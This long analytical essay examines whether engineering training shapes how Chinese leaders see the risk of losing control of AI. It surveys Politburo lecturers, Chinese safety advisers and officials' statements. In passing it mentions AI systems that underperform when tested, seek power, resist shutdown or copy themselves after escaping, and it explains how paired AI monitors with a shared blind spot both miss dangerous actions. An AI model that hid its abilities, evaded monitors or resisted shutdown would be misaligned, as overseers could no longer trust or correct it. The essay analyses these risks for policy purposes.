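An experiment can go further by assigning training at random. Dos Passos and Cubillos describe trials in which researchers taught some entrepreneurs to make decisions scientifically, by forming a theory about their business and testing hypotheses derived from it. The trained entrepreneurs performed better on average. In a later trial, however, the training raised revenue only at more developed firms, and revenue at the youngest firms fell. So training can change how people decide, and not just reflect differences that were already there, but it doesn't always help. These trials studied entrepreneurs rather than city leaders, and a course in testing business ideas is much narrower than an engineering degree.

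Where students choose their subject freely, a taste for order may lead some of them to engineering. But many of the Chinese engineers who reached the top around 2000 had had little chance to study law or social science, so their choice of subject is weaker evidence about their personalities. If engineers elsewhere govern differently mainly because of the kind of people who choose the subject, the effect should have been weaker in that generation of Chinese leaders, but about as strong if the training itself matters. Nobody seems to have tested this.

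### Dan Wang's "engineering state"

Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, makes a much larger claim in his book *Breakneck* (2025). The Hoover Institution summarises it as saying that China is an "engineering state" that relentlessly pursues huge projects, while the United States has become a "lawyerly society" that blocks things, "good and bad". Wang admires much of what China has built and wants Americans to learn from it. But *Empire of Engineers* (Wang, 2025), an extract from the book, also covers the human cost when engineers move from building bridges to managing people.

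His main example is the one-child policy, which China adopted in 1980 and abolished in 2016. According to The Spectator's *Is China riding for a fall?*, a review of the book, missile scientists devised the policy using a faulty model from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. The approach is natural for missile designers, whose guidance systems compare a missile's path with its target and adjust the fins until the two match. The scientists treated population size as the path and the number of births as the fins. But people, unlike missiles, may want more children and hide them from the authorities. The Irish Times (2025) writes that what leaders saw as a modern, scientific approach led to a brutal campaign of forced sterilisations and abortions. Over three and a half decades, China carried out almost as many abortions as the United States now has people, though that total includes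 both forced abortions and those that women chose.

Wang's second example is zero-Covid, the attempt to eliminate the virus through mass testing and lockdowns, which China abandoned in late 2022. Here too the state focused on a single number, new infections, and tried to reduce it to zero however much this harmed people locked in their homes. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, quotes Wang as saying that Beijing's solutions can be scarier than China's problems.

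The one-child policy and zero-Covid both fit the idea of engineering applied to society, but neither began when engineers dominated the leadership. China had hardly any technocrats in high office when the one-child policy began. The scientists who designed it were advisers, and politicians without technical training chose to listen to them. The engineers who later dominated the leadership kept the policy, but technocrats were rare on the Politburo again by the time zero-Covid began. If engineers in high office caused such policies, the worst examples should have come around 2000, when there were most of them.

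Shanghai's experience also counts against the idea that leaders' degrees explain how they govern. The reviewer for Inside Story heard from friends in China that the city had handled Covid flexibly and well until Beijing imposed a much harsher policy. Li Qiang, who trained in agricultural mechanisation, was the city's Party secretary in both periods, so his education can't explain the change.

Wang could reply that he is describing a tradition of government, not officials' degrees. The introduction to his extract says that China has been a nation of engineers "from imperial to communist rule". But imperial officials qualified by passing examinations in the Confucian classics. If they too belonged to an engineering state, the term refers to a taste for large projects and central control, and we can't use it to learn how an engineering education affects officials. Governments not led by engineers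 have also adopted such policies. New Zealand tried to eliminate Covid under a prime minister who had studied communications. President Trump has a degree in economics, yet Wang told NPR (2025) that Trump was learning "some of the worst elements of China", including careless use of economic data.

One-party rule is at least as good an explanation of why the two policies went so far. Many governments have had advisers with bad models, but in China parents couldn't sue to stop a forced abortion or vote out the officials who ordered it, and newspapers couldn't campaign against the policy. Wang's contrast between engineers and lawyers partly captures this, because lawyers protect individual rights. But China lacked independent courts, and filling the Politburo with law graduates wouldn't have created them.

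Others see the same facts more favourably or doubt that the contrast explains much. *The Benefits of Technocracy in China*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that many Chinese officials have a technical education and suggests that a "soft technocracy" could be progressive for the country. Cheng Li, writing for China-US Focus, thinks that leaders trained in a broader range of subjects may bring more diverse perspectives, especially to social issues. Sisson (2026) writes in *How China Builds* that the book mainly illustrates how little control any government has over a large and complex society, "whether composed of engineers or lawyers".

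### A danger with no track record

All these studies measure how officials handled problems with results they could count. Growth figures arrive every year, and in 2020 mayors could see the number of deaths every day, so an official with the wrong idea had some chance to notice and correct it. No official has yet had to deal with a powerful AI system that people can't stop, so researchers have no outcomes to compare. A serious loss of control might also leave little time to learn from mistakes.

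The Brazilian study comes closest to the case of AI risk, since Covid was new and the early data were poor. If its result is right, people with scientific backgrounds may be quicker to act on expert advice about an unfamiliar threat. But by the middle of 2020 most public health specialists recommended masks and distancing, so a mayor who trusted science knew what to do. AI scientists still disagree about how serious the danger of losing control is, so an official who respects expertise still has to decide which experts to believe.

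The designers of the one-child policy trusted a calculation that nobody could fully check for decades, and by then the harm was done. Technical training might lead an official to take an untested hazard seriously or to trust an untested method of control, and the research gives no good reason to expect one rather than the other. It gives even less reason to expect much from a degree that its holder never used, as in Xi's case, because the clearest effects in these studies come from officials' work experience.

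## How do China's leaders learn about AI?

China's leaders hear about AI from lecturers at study sessions, scientists who advise the government, company founders and their own officials. Outsiders can name many of these people but seldom know what they told the leaders. Several prominent advisers have warned publicly that people could lose control of AI. Others want faster growth or think the technology is overhyped. Xi's remarks contain traces of both kinds of advice.

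### The Politburo's lecturers

Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture at the first AI session in October 2018. According to DigiChina, he also sat on the committee that advised on carrying out the national AI plan. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has links to the military. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, according to ChinaTalk.

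The Logogram newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes that paper as one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI. The paper attributes the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Its proposed remedies are better understanding of AI systems, work on alignment and control, and common standards. Logogram finds much of the paper confused. In one passage, consciousness seems to mean an ability to learn efficiently, which developers should encourage, but elsewhere it is a quality that helps a system evade human control. The paper also recommends giving AI human values through evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection, but then calls this extremely difficult.

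Gao published the paper three years after his lecture, so it can't be the reason the Party chose him, and it doesn't show that he raised the subject with the Politburo in 2018.

Zheng Nanning, who works on computer vision and robotics at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo in April 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* records that he co-founded an AI institute at his university in 1986 and later started a national contest for driverless vehicles. In DigiChina's collection of comments on the session, Helen Toner calls him "old-school" and takes his selection as a sign that the Politburo wasn't especially interested in language models and agents. He may also have suited the government's industrial plans, in which robots have a large place.

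Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and said that some uses of technology have caused "disasters for humanity". He wants philosophers and lawyers to help deal with the risks. ChinaTalk's contributor concludes from such remarks, and from Gao's paper, that Xi's chosen experts resemble Geoffrey Hinton more than the scientists who dismiss the danger. The comparison goes too far for Zheng, whose reported remarks are far milder than Hinton's warning that AI could kill people. From 2016 to 2021 Zheng also listed giving machines "self-awareness" and emotions among the field's three great challenges. He presented this as a goal for researchers, whereas Gao's paper and the AI Safety Governance Framework treat it as a danger.

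Yu Xiaohui spoke at the January 2026 session on future industries where Xi mentioned technology getting out of control. The readout identifies him only by his employer, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), and notes that he also made policy suggestions (China Information News, 2026). Accounts of the session mention no writing by Yu on AI safety. But CAICT has tested AI models for safety, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), so Yu had colleagues who could have briefed him on loss of control. He may have raised it at the session, but Xi's drafters could equally have added the remark themselves.

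The Party doesn't publish the lectures or the slides, so outsiders can't settle such questions. The closest substitute for Zheng's lecture is a talk he gave in 2023 on machine behaviour and robots, which covered the reliability of AI systems and how people and machines work together, though he may have told the Politburo something quite different.

The leaders now spend more of these sessions on technology. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) puts the share at roughly a quarter under the current Politburo, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023. That would be about six of the 24 sessions held by the end of January 2026. Only two sessions since 2018 have been about AI itself. At 80 minutes a lecture, that is less than three hours of teaching, so the leaders must have learned most of what they know about AI elsewhere.

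### A lecture that is public

One lecture to senior officials was published in full. In the autumn of 2018 Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, addressed the standing committee of the national legislature. The published text, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), mostly covers the history of AI, industry and international competition.

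He told the legislators that opinion on AI was divided between an "angel camp" and a "devil camp", which considered AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He listed misconceptions, including the beliefs that AI was about to surpass human intelligence and that robots would rule the world within 30 years and enslave people. He worried that these beliefs would hold back AI's development. In his view AI did well at narrow tasks, such as recognising faces, while general intelligence was still "in its starting phase".

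Tan did acknowledge some risks. He cited a foreign report on the malicious use of AI and mentioned "loss of control over security", loss of privacy and loss of moral standards as possible social problems. He also warned of a financial bubble.

Gao lectured to the Politburo at about the same time, so Tan's text is a fair guide to what a respected Chinese scientist thought senior officials should hear in 2018. General-purpose models have improved enormously since then, so the text is unreliable evidence of what officials hear now. But a legislator who has learned little about AI since 2018 could still regard the idea of machines escaping human control as a popular misunderstanding that a leading scientist had corrected.

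### Blind men and an elephant

Xi has said that officials need to know more about technology. At the end of his January 2026 speech to the Politburo, he recalled his earlier warning that "we" can't afford to be like blind men feeling an elephant (盲人摸象), ignorant of where technology is heading. In the fable, each man touches one part of the animal and mistakes it for the whole. Xi told leading officials at all levels to study frontier science so that they would "know technology, understand industry and be good at making decisions".

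He made no exception for officials with technical degrees. He evidently thinks a 1980s degree in rocketry or metalworking is not enough for making decisions about today's new technologies. He was probably worried about ignorance that wastes money, because he introduced the remark by saying that future industries change fast and carry high risks for decision-makers. But officials who can't tell a promising technology from a fad will also have trouble judging a company's claim that its AI agent is safe.

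Xi had already told officials in 2018 to study the leading edge of science and grasp how AI develops. He was still asking more than seven years later, which suggests he wasn't satisfied with the results.

The training that officials receive is much less clear. Gore notes that lower levels of the Party and government run study programmes modelled on the Politburo's, and Li Qiang led a State Council session on AI in February 2026. A reading list that Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) sent to its Party committees in May 2025 gives some idea of what Party study of AI involves. Its 12 compulsory items include the readout of Xi's April session on AI, and three further articles on AI are optional. Judging by their titles, two of these are about opportunity and economic development. The third is a philosopher's reflections on generative AI. Gao Wen, who had earlier taught the Politburo about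 AI, wrote one of the first two, on seizing AI's "historic opportunity" and understanding Xi's remarks about it.

The list was for a university's staff and students, so it is only weak evidence of what officials study. Reading of this kind teaches people the leadership's priorities, but is unlikely to teach them how a language model works or why one might deceive its testers. Some officials may well take technical courses too, but there is little public information about these courses.

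### Scientists who warn of loss of control

| Expert | Main posts | Best public evidence of access |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Head of Tsinghua's College of AI | A letter from Xi in 2024 |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and head of an AI governance institute, both at Tsinghua | Three lectures at Politburo study sessions; adviser to the State Council |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | A seat on the national AI governance committee |
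| Zhang Ya-Qin | Senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led from abroad | Little that is public |

Yao has given the starkest warnings. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that humans had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have jointly warned of existential risks.

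Xi's letter to Yao was a reply to one Yao had sent him. Singer and colleagues describe Xi's letter as praise for Yao's scientific work. Yao's undergraduate programme at Tsinghua has trained many of the people behind China's leading AI start-ups, so Xi had good reason to honour him whatever he thought of Yao's warnings. The letter shows that Yao can reach Xi and that Xi respects him, but it is weak evidence that Xi agrees with him about the danger.

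The evidence for Xue's influence is better. He chaired the expert committee whose phrase "under human control" reappeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Xue is also an expert on disasters, and his last lecture to the Politburo, in 2019, was on emergency management. The wording of Xi's 2025 request for AI warning and emergency systems could have come from emergency planners or from AI safety specialists. Xue belongs to both groups, but nobody has shown that he contributed to the wording.

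Another of Xue's phrases may have reached Xi with a different meaning. A 2024 report, with Xue as lead author, called AI safety a "global public good" because one country's precautions protect everyone, as containing an epidemic does. In April 2025 Xi said that AI itself could be an "international public good". In DigiChina's collection, Scott Singer says Xi borrowed the term from international statements on AI safety, one of which Xue had signed. ChinaTalk's contributor thinks the influence plausible but notes that Xi was talking about the benefits of AI, particularly for developing countries. Xue was arguing for precautions, while Xi was arguing for spreading Chinese technology.

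Zeng's committee seat gives him a formal channel to the government, and his Beijing institute appears to test Chinese models for safety. He also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Zhang's known work on AI risk is mostly international.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Some of these experts gained a shared platform in February 2025, when CnAISDA debuted at the AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry, including CAICT. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua, helped build the association.

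Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people for their study of the association. They found that after Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, several Chinese groups competed to become China's counterpart. Institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some already claimed the role on their websites. The government avoided choosing between them by putting existing organisations into a network.

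The British and American institutes test companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice carry out a cyberattack. CnAISDA does no testing, though CAICT and the Shanghai and Beijing laboratories do some. Their tests check, for example, whether a model will explain how to make dangerous chemicals and whether it says things the government considers harmful to China's image. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear. CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks with other countries' institutes. It also advises the government, and its leaders credibly claim official support, but its exact relationship with the state is uncertain.

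The other industry ministry body, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a surprising member because it works mainly with industries such as semiconductors and has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative help, or to speak for economic development among the many safety specialists.

They think the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. They still count its creation as a victory for people who had warned about catastrophic risks for years, and think the association may have influenced Xi's remarks of April 2025. They proposed the World AI Conference that July as an early test of its influence within China. The association did poorly on that test, since Li Qiang spoke there about risk only in general terms. Xi's warning at the same conference a year later is closer to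 what they hoped for, though it doesn't show who persuaded him.

### Advisers who want growth or doubt the hype

Experts who warn of catastrophe compete for leaders' attention with people who have more immediate concerns. Soon after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Li Qiang and Xi. A founder can show leaders a working product that makes China look strong, while a scientist who warns about loss of control has only an argument about the future and some worrying experiments, many of them on American models.

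*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a group of "accelerationist" advisers who see AI as a remedy for China's economic troubles. They say it will drive growth in every other industry. Fu quotes a bank economist who expects AI to offset some of the damage from an ageing population. This kind of advice is easy for the leadership to accept because it offers growth without painful reforms.

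Fu writes mainly about people who doubt these promises. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that enthusiasts exaggerate isolated successes. Sun Weimin, as chief engineer of the CAC, said in April 2025 that large models were overhyped and still far from being real tools of production. Yet five months later, experts working under the CAC's guidance published the Framework's expanded warning about AI that seeks power. The two views are compatible, because a model that disappoints today may improve quickly, but an official who listened only to Sun would see little reason to hurry.

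A person can also doubt large models and still expect very powerful AI. Song-Chun Zhu runs a state-backed programme to build AGI, but he calls the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance" and objects that the fashion for large models has pushed basic research aside.

Other sceptics worry about waste. At the legislature's annual meeting in 2025, Tan Tieniu said that provinces and cities didn't all need to duplicate the same AI projects, which could leave them with bad debts. In July Xi asked a conference on cities whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and electric cars. Several people were making this argument, so Tan may not have been the source. But Xi discussed it in more detail than he has ever discussed loss of control, which suggests that he finds wasted money easier to grasp or more pressing.

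Economists have warned of the danger to jobs. Cai Fang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says that industrial robots have already displaced Chinese workers and that the gains from new technology don't trickle down into employment.

The heads of two CnAISDA laboratories want both rapid progress and more safety work. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed an open letter in 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By 2025 he was arguing for stronger safeguards rather than weaker AI. Logogram notes that his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that AI's safety should improve as fast as its abilities, and his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Leaders who listen to them will hear that AI is risky, but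 that China can deal with the risk while it keeps building.

### What may not reach the top

Ministries have their own interests in what leaders hear. CAICT tests models for safety, but it belongs to the industry ministry, whose main task is to help industry grow. If its staff found that a leading Chinese model resisted being switched off, their report would probably pass through officials whose success depends on companies selling such models. Those officials might forward it at once or ask for more tests.

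Local leaders have similar reasons to prefer good news. Fu quotes the Party secretary of Guangxi, a region of little importance to the AI industry, saying that the region "cannot be absent" from the field. Officials who have staked money and their reputations on AI are unlikely to be the first to tell Beijing that it is dangerous.

Experts also have careers to consider. According to ChinaTalk, the Party picks study-session lecturers who will say what Xi expects. A scientist who hopes to be invited has reason to avoid surprising him. Warning about AI can also help a career. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Logogram suspects that some other scientists talk about safety partly to look farsighted.

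Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party in public, but Logogram finds that they have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership hasn't settled on a position. Loss of control was such a subject for years. Huang wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, and Yao gave his warning in Shanghai two years before Xi spoke of loss of control there. Neither was repeating an official line, so their statements are good evidence of what they believed. Now that Xi has spoken of forestalling loss of control, experts can raise it more safely, but it is harder to tell whether they believe what they say or are following the Party.

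Limits on training are a more delicate subject, since Xi has never proposed any. In his *People's Daily* interview, translated by Pekingnology, Xue said that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to "hit the pause button". When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue described his fear of AI that improves itself, but didn't say whether China should pause.

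## Does engineering training explain how China's leaders see loss of control?

Engineering training can't explain why Xi Jinping's warnings about AI changed, and no good evidence shows that it makes China's leaders understand loss of control better than other leaders do. The training may still help some of them follow a technical argument. Several outsiders believe it does, although the best-documented case is a single conversation with one man.

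### The claim and its witnesses

The fullest version of the claim comes from an internet forum comment by a Westerner with business experience in China. In the commenter's experience, emotional appeals don't work on senior Chinese officials, especially from Western intellectuals, but the officials readily discuss safety, knock-on effects and the behaviour of complex systems if someone presents them scientifically. The commenter also says that they need less help from specialists to follow a diagram, that they are better at telling a sound expert from a bad one, and that the Chinese government can both carry out plans over decades and change course quickly. If all this is right, a researcher with a solid technical case that AI could escape human control should get a better hearing in Beijing than in Washington, and the Chinese government could act on it.

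The commenter describes private conversations but doesn't say that AI came up in any of them. The commenter also assumes that most senior leaders are engineers, which was true around 2000 but isn't now.

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known person to make the claim. In October 2025 he told the comedian Jon Stewart, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that he had discussed AI with a Politburo member who had done postdoctoral research in engineering at Imperial College London. Hinton said the man "really understood" that AI will become more intelligent than people and that someone must work out how to stop it from taking over. He added that many Chinese leaders are engineers and understand AI "much better than a bunch of lawyers". Chang and Hsiao report in *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance* that he had already praised Chinese leaders'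 engineering backgrounds to the Financial Times.

Hinton didn't name the man, who was almost certainly Chen Jining, then Shanghai's Party secretary. Chen has a doctorate from Imperial. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records that the two met on 24 July 2025, and that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and spoke of building a robust governance framework.

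Few people are better placed than Hinton to judge whether someone understands the danger, but he was a famous guest and Chen had good reason to be agreeable. Chen had also been president of Tsinghua and ran a city with many AI companies, so he had plenty of chances to learn about AI whatever his degree. Hinton generalized from Chen alone to "a lot of the Chinese leadership". The authorities have since put Chen under investigation.

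Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, repeats the claim at second hand. In the episode *Chinese AI*, he says that China's approach to AI sounds as cautious as one might expect from "a country run by engineers", though he admits that he has never been to China. His guest, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing, said that the people who build technology and the people who make policy are closely connected in China's AI cities, whereas Silicon Valley and Washington have quite different cultures. Such connections could keep officials well informed whatever they had studied.

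Elon Musk made a political argument to Chinese leaders rather than a technical one. After visiting China in May 2023, he told two members of the US Congress he had warned senior leaders there that a digital superintelligence could usurp the Communist Party's power. He thought the warning had "resonated", the South China Morning Post reports. The people he met included the foreign minister, according to The Washington Times (2023). Musk had reason to speak well of his hosts, since Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, and Edgerton quotes him as admitting to "some vested interests in China". If he read the leaders correctly, they responded to a threat to their power, which they could understand without engineering training.

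American officials who negotiated with China found less openness. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy under President Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave AI safety "the cold shoulder" and only gradually came to see no major downside to having it on the agenda. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some on the American side complained privately that the talks hadn't seriously addressed the risks of frontier AI.

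The foreign ministry runs China's AI diplomacy, which may be the only reason the delegation lacked people who could argue technical points. Their absence therefore may not be evidence that China's leaders don't enjoy technical argument.

### How training could help

Engineers learn to plan for failure. Someone who designs a lift works out the heaviest load the cable should ever carry, then chooses a cable that could hold much more. If the cable should never carry more than one tonne and breaks at ten, it has a safety factor of ten. The extra strength allows for problems the designer hasn't foreseen, including the designer's own mistakes. An official who thinks this way might pay for precautions against an AI escape without waiting for proof that one will happen.

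Many engineers also study feedback, in which a controller measures what a system is doing and corrects it, which it has to do quickly enough. Suppose an escaped AI agent doubles the number of its copies every hour, and its developer checks for escapes every 12 hours. If one copy gets out just after a check, there will be 4,096 by the next. Someone trained in control engineering would probably ask at once how fast Xi's monitoring and early warning systems are meant to work.

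Reactor designers worry about common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a company uses two AI monitors to watch an agent, and each misses one dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, the pair will still miss one in 100. Li Ganjie, the Politburo member who worked in nuclear safety, would probably see this problem quickly, though he has no known role in AI policy.

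Engineering training could also make officials more willing to consider the argument about alignment. Engineers often meet programs that optimise the wrong thing. For example, a program set to minimise a factory's energy use could do so by stopping production. This experience may make the idea that a machine might pursue the wrong goal sound less like science fiction.

All this is plausible, but no Chinese leader is known to have reasoned about AI in this way. Ding Xuexiang's comparison with a car's brakes comes closest, but someone without engineering training could also have made it.

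### How training could hurt

The same training could make an official overconfident, because most engineers work on machines that people designed part by part. Hinton told Stewart that ordinary software does what its programmers expect as long as it follows the rules they wrote, but nobody writes such rules for a language model. Its developers train it to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, which adjusts the strength of the connections in its network. People then shape its behaviour by approving or rejecting its answers. Hinton called this step "fairly superficial", because someone else can take the same model and shape it differently.

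The safety factor is much less useful for a system of this kind. An engineer can trust a cable's rating because manufacturers have pulled similar cables until they broke, but nobody can calculate how much pressure it takes to make a language model disobey. Tests are also less reliable. A cable bears the same weight whether or not an inspector is there, but Hinton says AI systems already pretend to be less capable than they are when people test them. An official used to testing cables might accept a good result from an AI system too easily.

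Most of the Politburo's technocrats trained in fields where engineers build things to a specification, such as forging, weapons, spacecraft and reactors. Chen Jining's training in environmental engineering may have prepared him better to think about losing control of AI, because environmental engineers work with systems nobody designed, such as rivers and air.

Engineers aren't the only people confident that AI can be controlled. Tse mentioned a survey, taken after ChatGPT appeared, in which the Chinese public accepted that artificial general intelligence might threaten human existence but still wanted it developed because they thought the risks were largely controllable. Expertise in AI itself can reduce that confidence. MIRI quotes the AI researcher Zeng Yi as saying that nobody has "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophe.

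Engineers may also prefer building things to worrying about them. Sihao Huang, a technology policy researcher, said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that engineers in places like Shenzhen were anxious about trailing the United States and trying very hard to catch up. Lawfare describes the leaders of Chinese AI companies as quietly making tools, not "philosophizing about societal transformation". But engineers also run much of the American AI industry, and several company heads there have warned of catastrophe for years. The silence of Chinese founders therefore probably has more to do with China than with engineering.

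Those American executives kept building AI anyway. Hinton thinks Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks and don't care, because they want money, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report on his Guardian interview. He may be unfair to them, but he is right that people can understand a danger without acting on it. China's leaders could understand the risk as well as Hinton says and still press ahead.

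### Xi's message changed, but his degree didn't

Xi's chemical engineering degree can't by itself explain why he came to see a danger in frontier AI, because he finished it in 1979, long before his view changed. When he spoke to the Politburo in 2018, he mentioned AI's "potential risks", but the Jamestown Foundation (2025) notes that he treated breakthroughs in frontier AI as a source of national power. In 2026 he told the world to forestall "loss of control".

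Xi's engineering training could still have made him quicker to react once AI became more worrying, even though the training itself hadn't changed. We can't check this directly, because China has only one general secretary at a time and we can't see how one without a technical degree would have responded to the same events.

Xi also doesn't seem to have been quick to raise loss of control, though comparing dates is a rougher check. The science ministry's expert committee and Ambassador Zhang Jun had both raised it publicly by July 2023, but Xi isn't known to have spoken of technology getting out of control until January 2026. He may have worried about it privately before then. His staff also draft his speeches, so their training could matter as much as his own, and outsiders know nothing about it.

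### Officials sorted by training

If engineering helps officials to recognise the danger, those with technical training should mention it more often than the others.

| Official | Training or career | Post when speaking | Public words on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chemical engineering degree; political career | General secretary | "Forestall loss of control" (2026) |
| Ding Xuexiang | Forging technology; 17 years at a materials institute | Vice premier | None by name; warned of "disorderly competition" |
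| Li Qiang | Agricultural mechanisation; political career | Premier | None by name in his 2025 Shanghai speech |
| Yin Hejun | Electronics; research career | Science minister | None in his 2026 essay |
| Chen Jining | Environmental engineering; research career | Shanghai Party secretary | None known; Hinton describes a private talk |
| Zhang Jun | Diplomatic career | UN ambassador | "Risks beyond human control"; a stop button (2023) |
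| Fu Cong | Diplomatic career | UN ambassador | None reported from his 2024 speech |
| Chen Yixin | Party and security career | Minister of state security | None among his six risks |
| Li Lecheng | Local government career | Industry minister | None in his 2026 article |
| Wang Lihong | Not publicly established | Deputy bureau head, CAC | "Extreme loss of control" (2026) |

Among these nine officials, those with technical training have been no more likely than the others to publicly name loss of control as a danger. One of the five with technical training has done so, as has one of the four with other careers. The one with technical training is Xi, who studied engineering but never worked as an engineer. Ding and Yin, who had long technical careers, have not named the danger. The numbers are far too small to prove anything, and a single new speech could change them.

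The officials' jobs explain their remarks better than their fields of study do. Zhang, Wang and Xi were all speaking on occasions that called for some mention of AI's dangers.

The Party's appointments could also make a real effect of engineering training harder to see, because technocrats more often hold the posts that promote technology. Yin may be more worried about AI than Wang is, but his job is to help China win a technological race. If the two swapped posts, Yin might be the one warning of extreme loss of control.

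Comparing people who held the same post would remove part of this problem. If Jin Zhuanglong, the former industry minister with an aerospace background, had written more about uncontrollable machines than his successor, Li Lecheng, Jin's training might explain the difference, but so might changes in AI between their terms. The two ministers would also differ in other ways, as the two UN ambassadors did.

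### Leaders and scientists elsewhere

Outside China, people with and without technical training come down on both sides.

| | Warn that people could lose control of AI | Doubt or play down the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Technical training | Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Christiano | Yann LeCun, Jensen Huang |
| No technical training | Rishi Sunak, Bernie Sanders | Donald Trump |

Hinton and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the same technology, disagree about its dangers. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton thinks AI systems will naturally seek power and try to preserve themselves, while LeCun is much more optimistic. Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Huang, an electrical engineer who used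 to run the chip company Nvidia, has dismissed Hinton's 10 per cent estimate of the danger as "not grounded on science". Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports both remarks.

Politicians without technical training also differ on AI risk. Sunak, who studied philosophy, politics and economics, said as Britain's prime minister in October 2023 that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most extreme cases. Xi is not known to have raised the subject until more than two years later. Sanders, an American senator who has spent most of his life in politics, warned of AI's "rapid and uncontrolled development" in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* and called for agreed "redlines" on dangerous behaviour. Hinton told Stewart that Sanders was "getting the idea". Trump, by contrast, wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart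 president, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He later spoke in favour of moderate regulation.

Hinton's remarks undermine his explanation. In the interview where he ranked China's engineers above lawyers, he also said European leaders understand the threat of AI taking over, and few of them are engineers. A year later António Costa, the president of the European Council and a lawyer by training, invited him to brief the EU's 27 leaders in Dublin. Freedom Bunker reports that those leaders had come mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China, so their interest in the danger didn't stop them from wanting to compete either.

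Leaders can therefore recognise the danger without technical training, and experts can dismiss it. This refutes the claim that training determines whether someone is concerned, but training could still make concern more likely, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. Researchers established the link between smoking and cancer by comparing rates in large groups. This table is too small for that kind of comparison, with only seven people, and most of them were chosen because their opinions are well known.

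### Other explanations

The Party's general wish for control is the most obvious alternative explanation. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* argues that an authoritarian state's need to control a huge and fast-changing society shapes how China approaches AI. Musk's story fits this well. But the Party wanted control just as much in 2018, so this wish, like Xi's degree, can't explain the change. It can explain why a warning about uncontrollable machines would interest officials of every background once someone made it.

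Xiaomeng Lu credits the progress of Chinese models with making Beijing take their safety more seriously, and the timing fits that explanation. But other things changed over the same years. DigiChina cites American chip controls and heavy economic pressure as part of the background to the April 2025 session.

Expert advice could have given leaders both the idea of losing control of AI and the words for it. The case for worrying about AI is also easy to find in the Chinese press. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a study of more than 60 mainland media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. Their summaries were urgent and credible, though they often avoided US-China competition and the Party's control. An official could learn the case from such articles without knowing any engineering.

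Among politicians who take the danger seriously, contact with worried scientists is at least as common as engineering training. Sanders brought American and Chinese scientists together at the US Capitol, Costa invited Hinton, and Chen met Hinton in Shanghai. But politicians choose whom to invite, so they may have been interested in the danger before they met the scientists.

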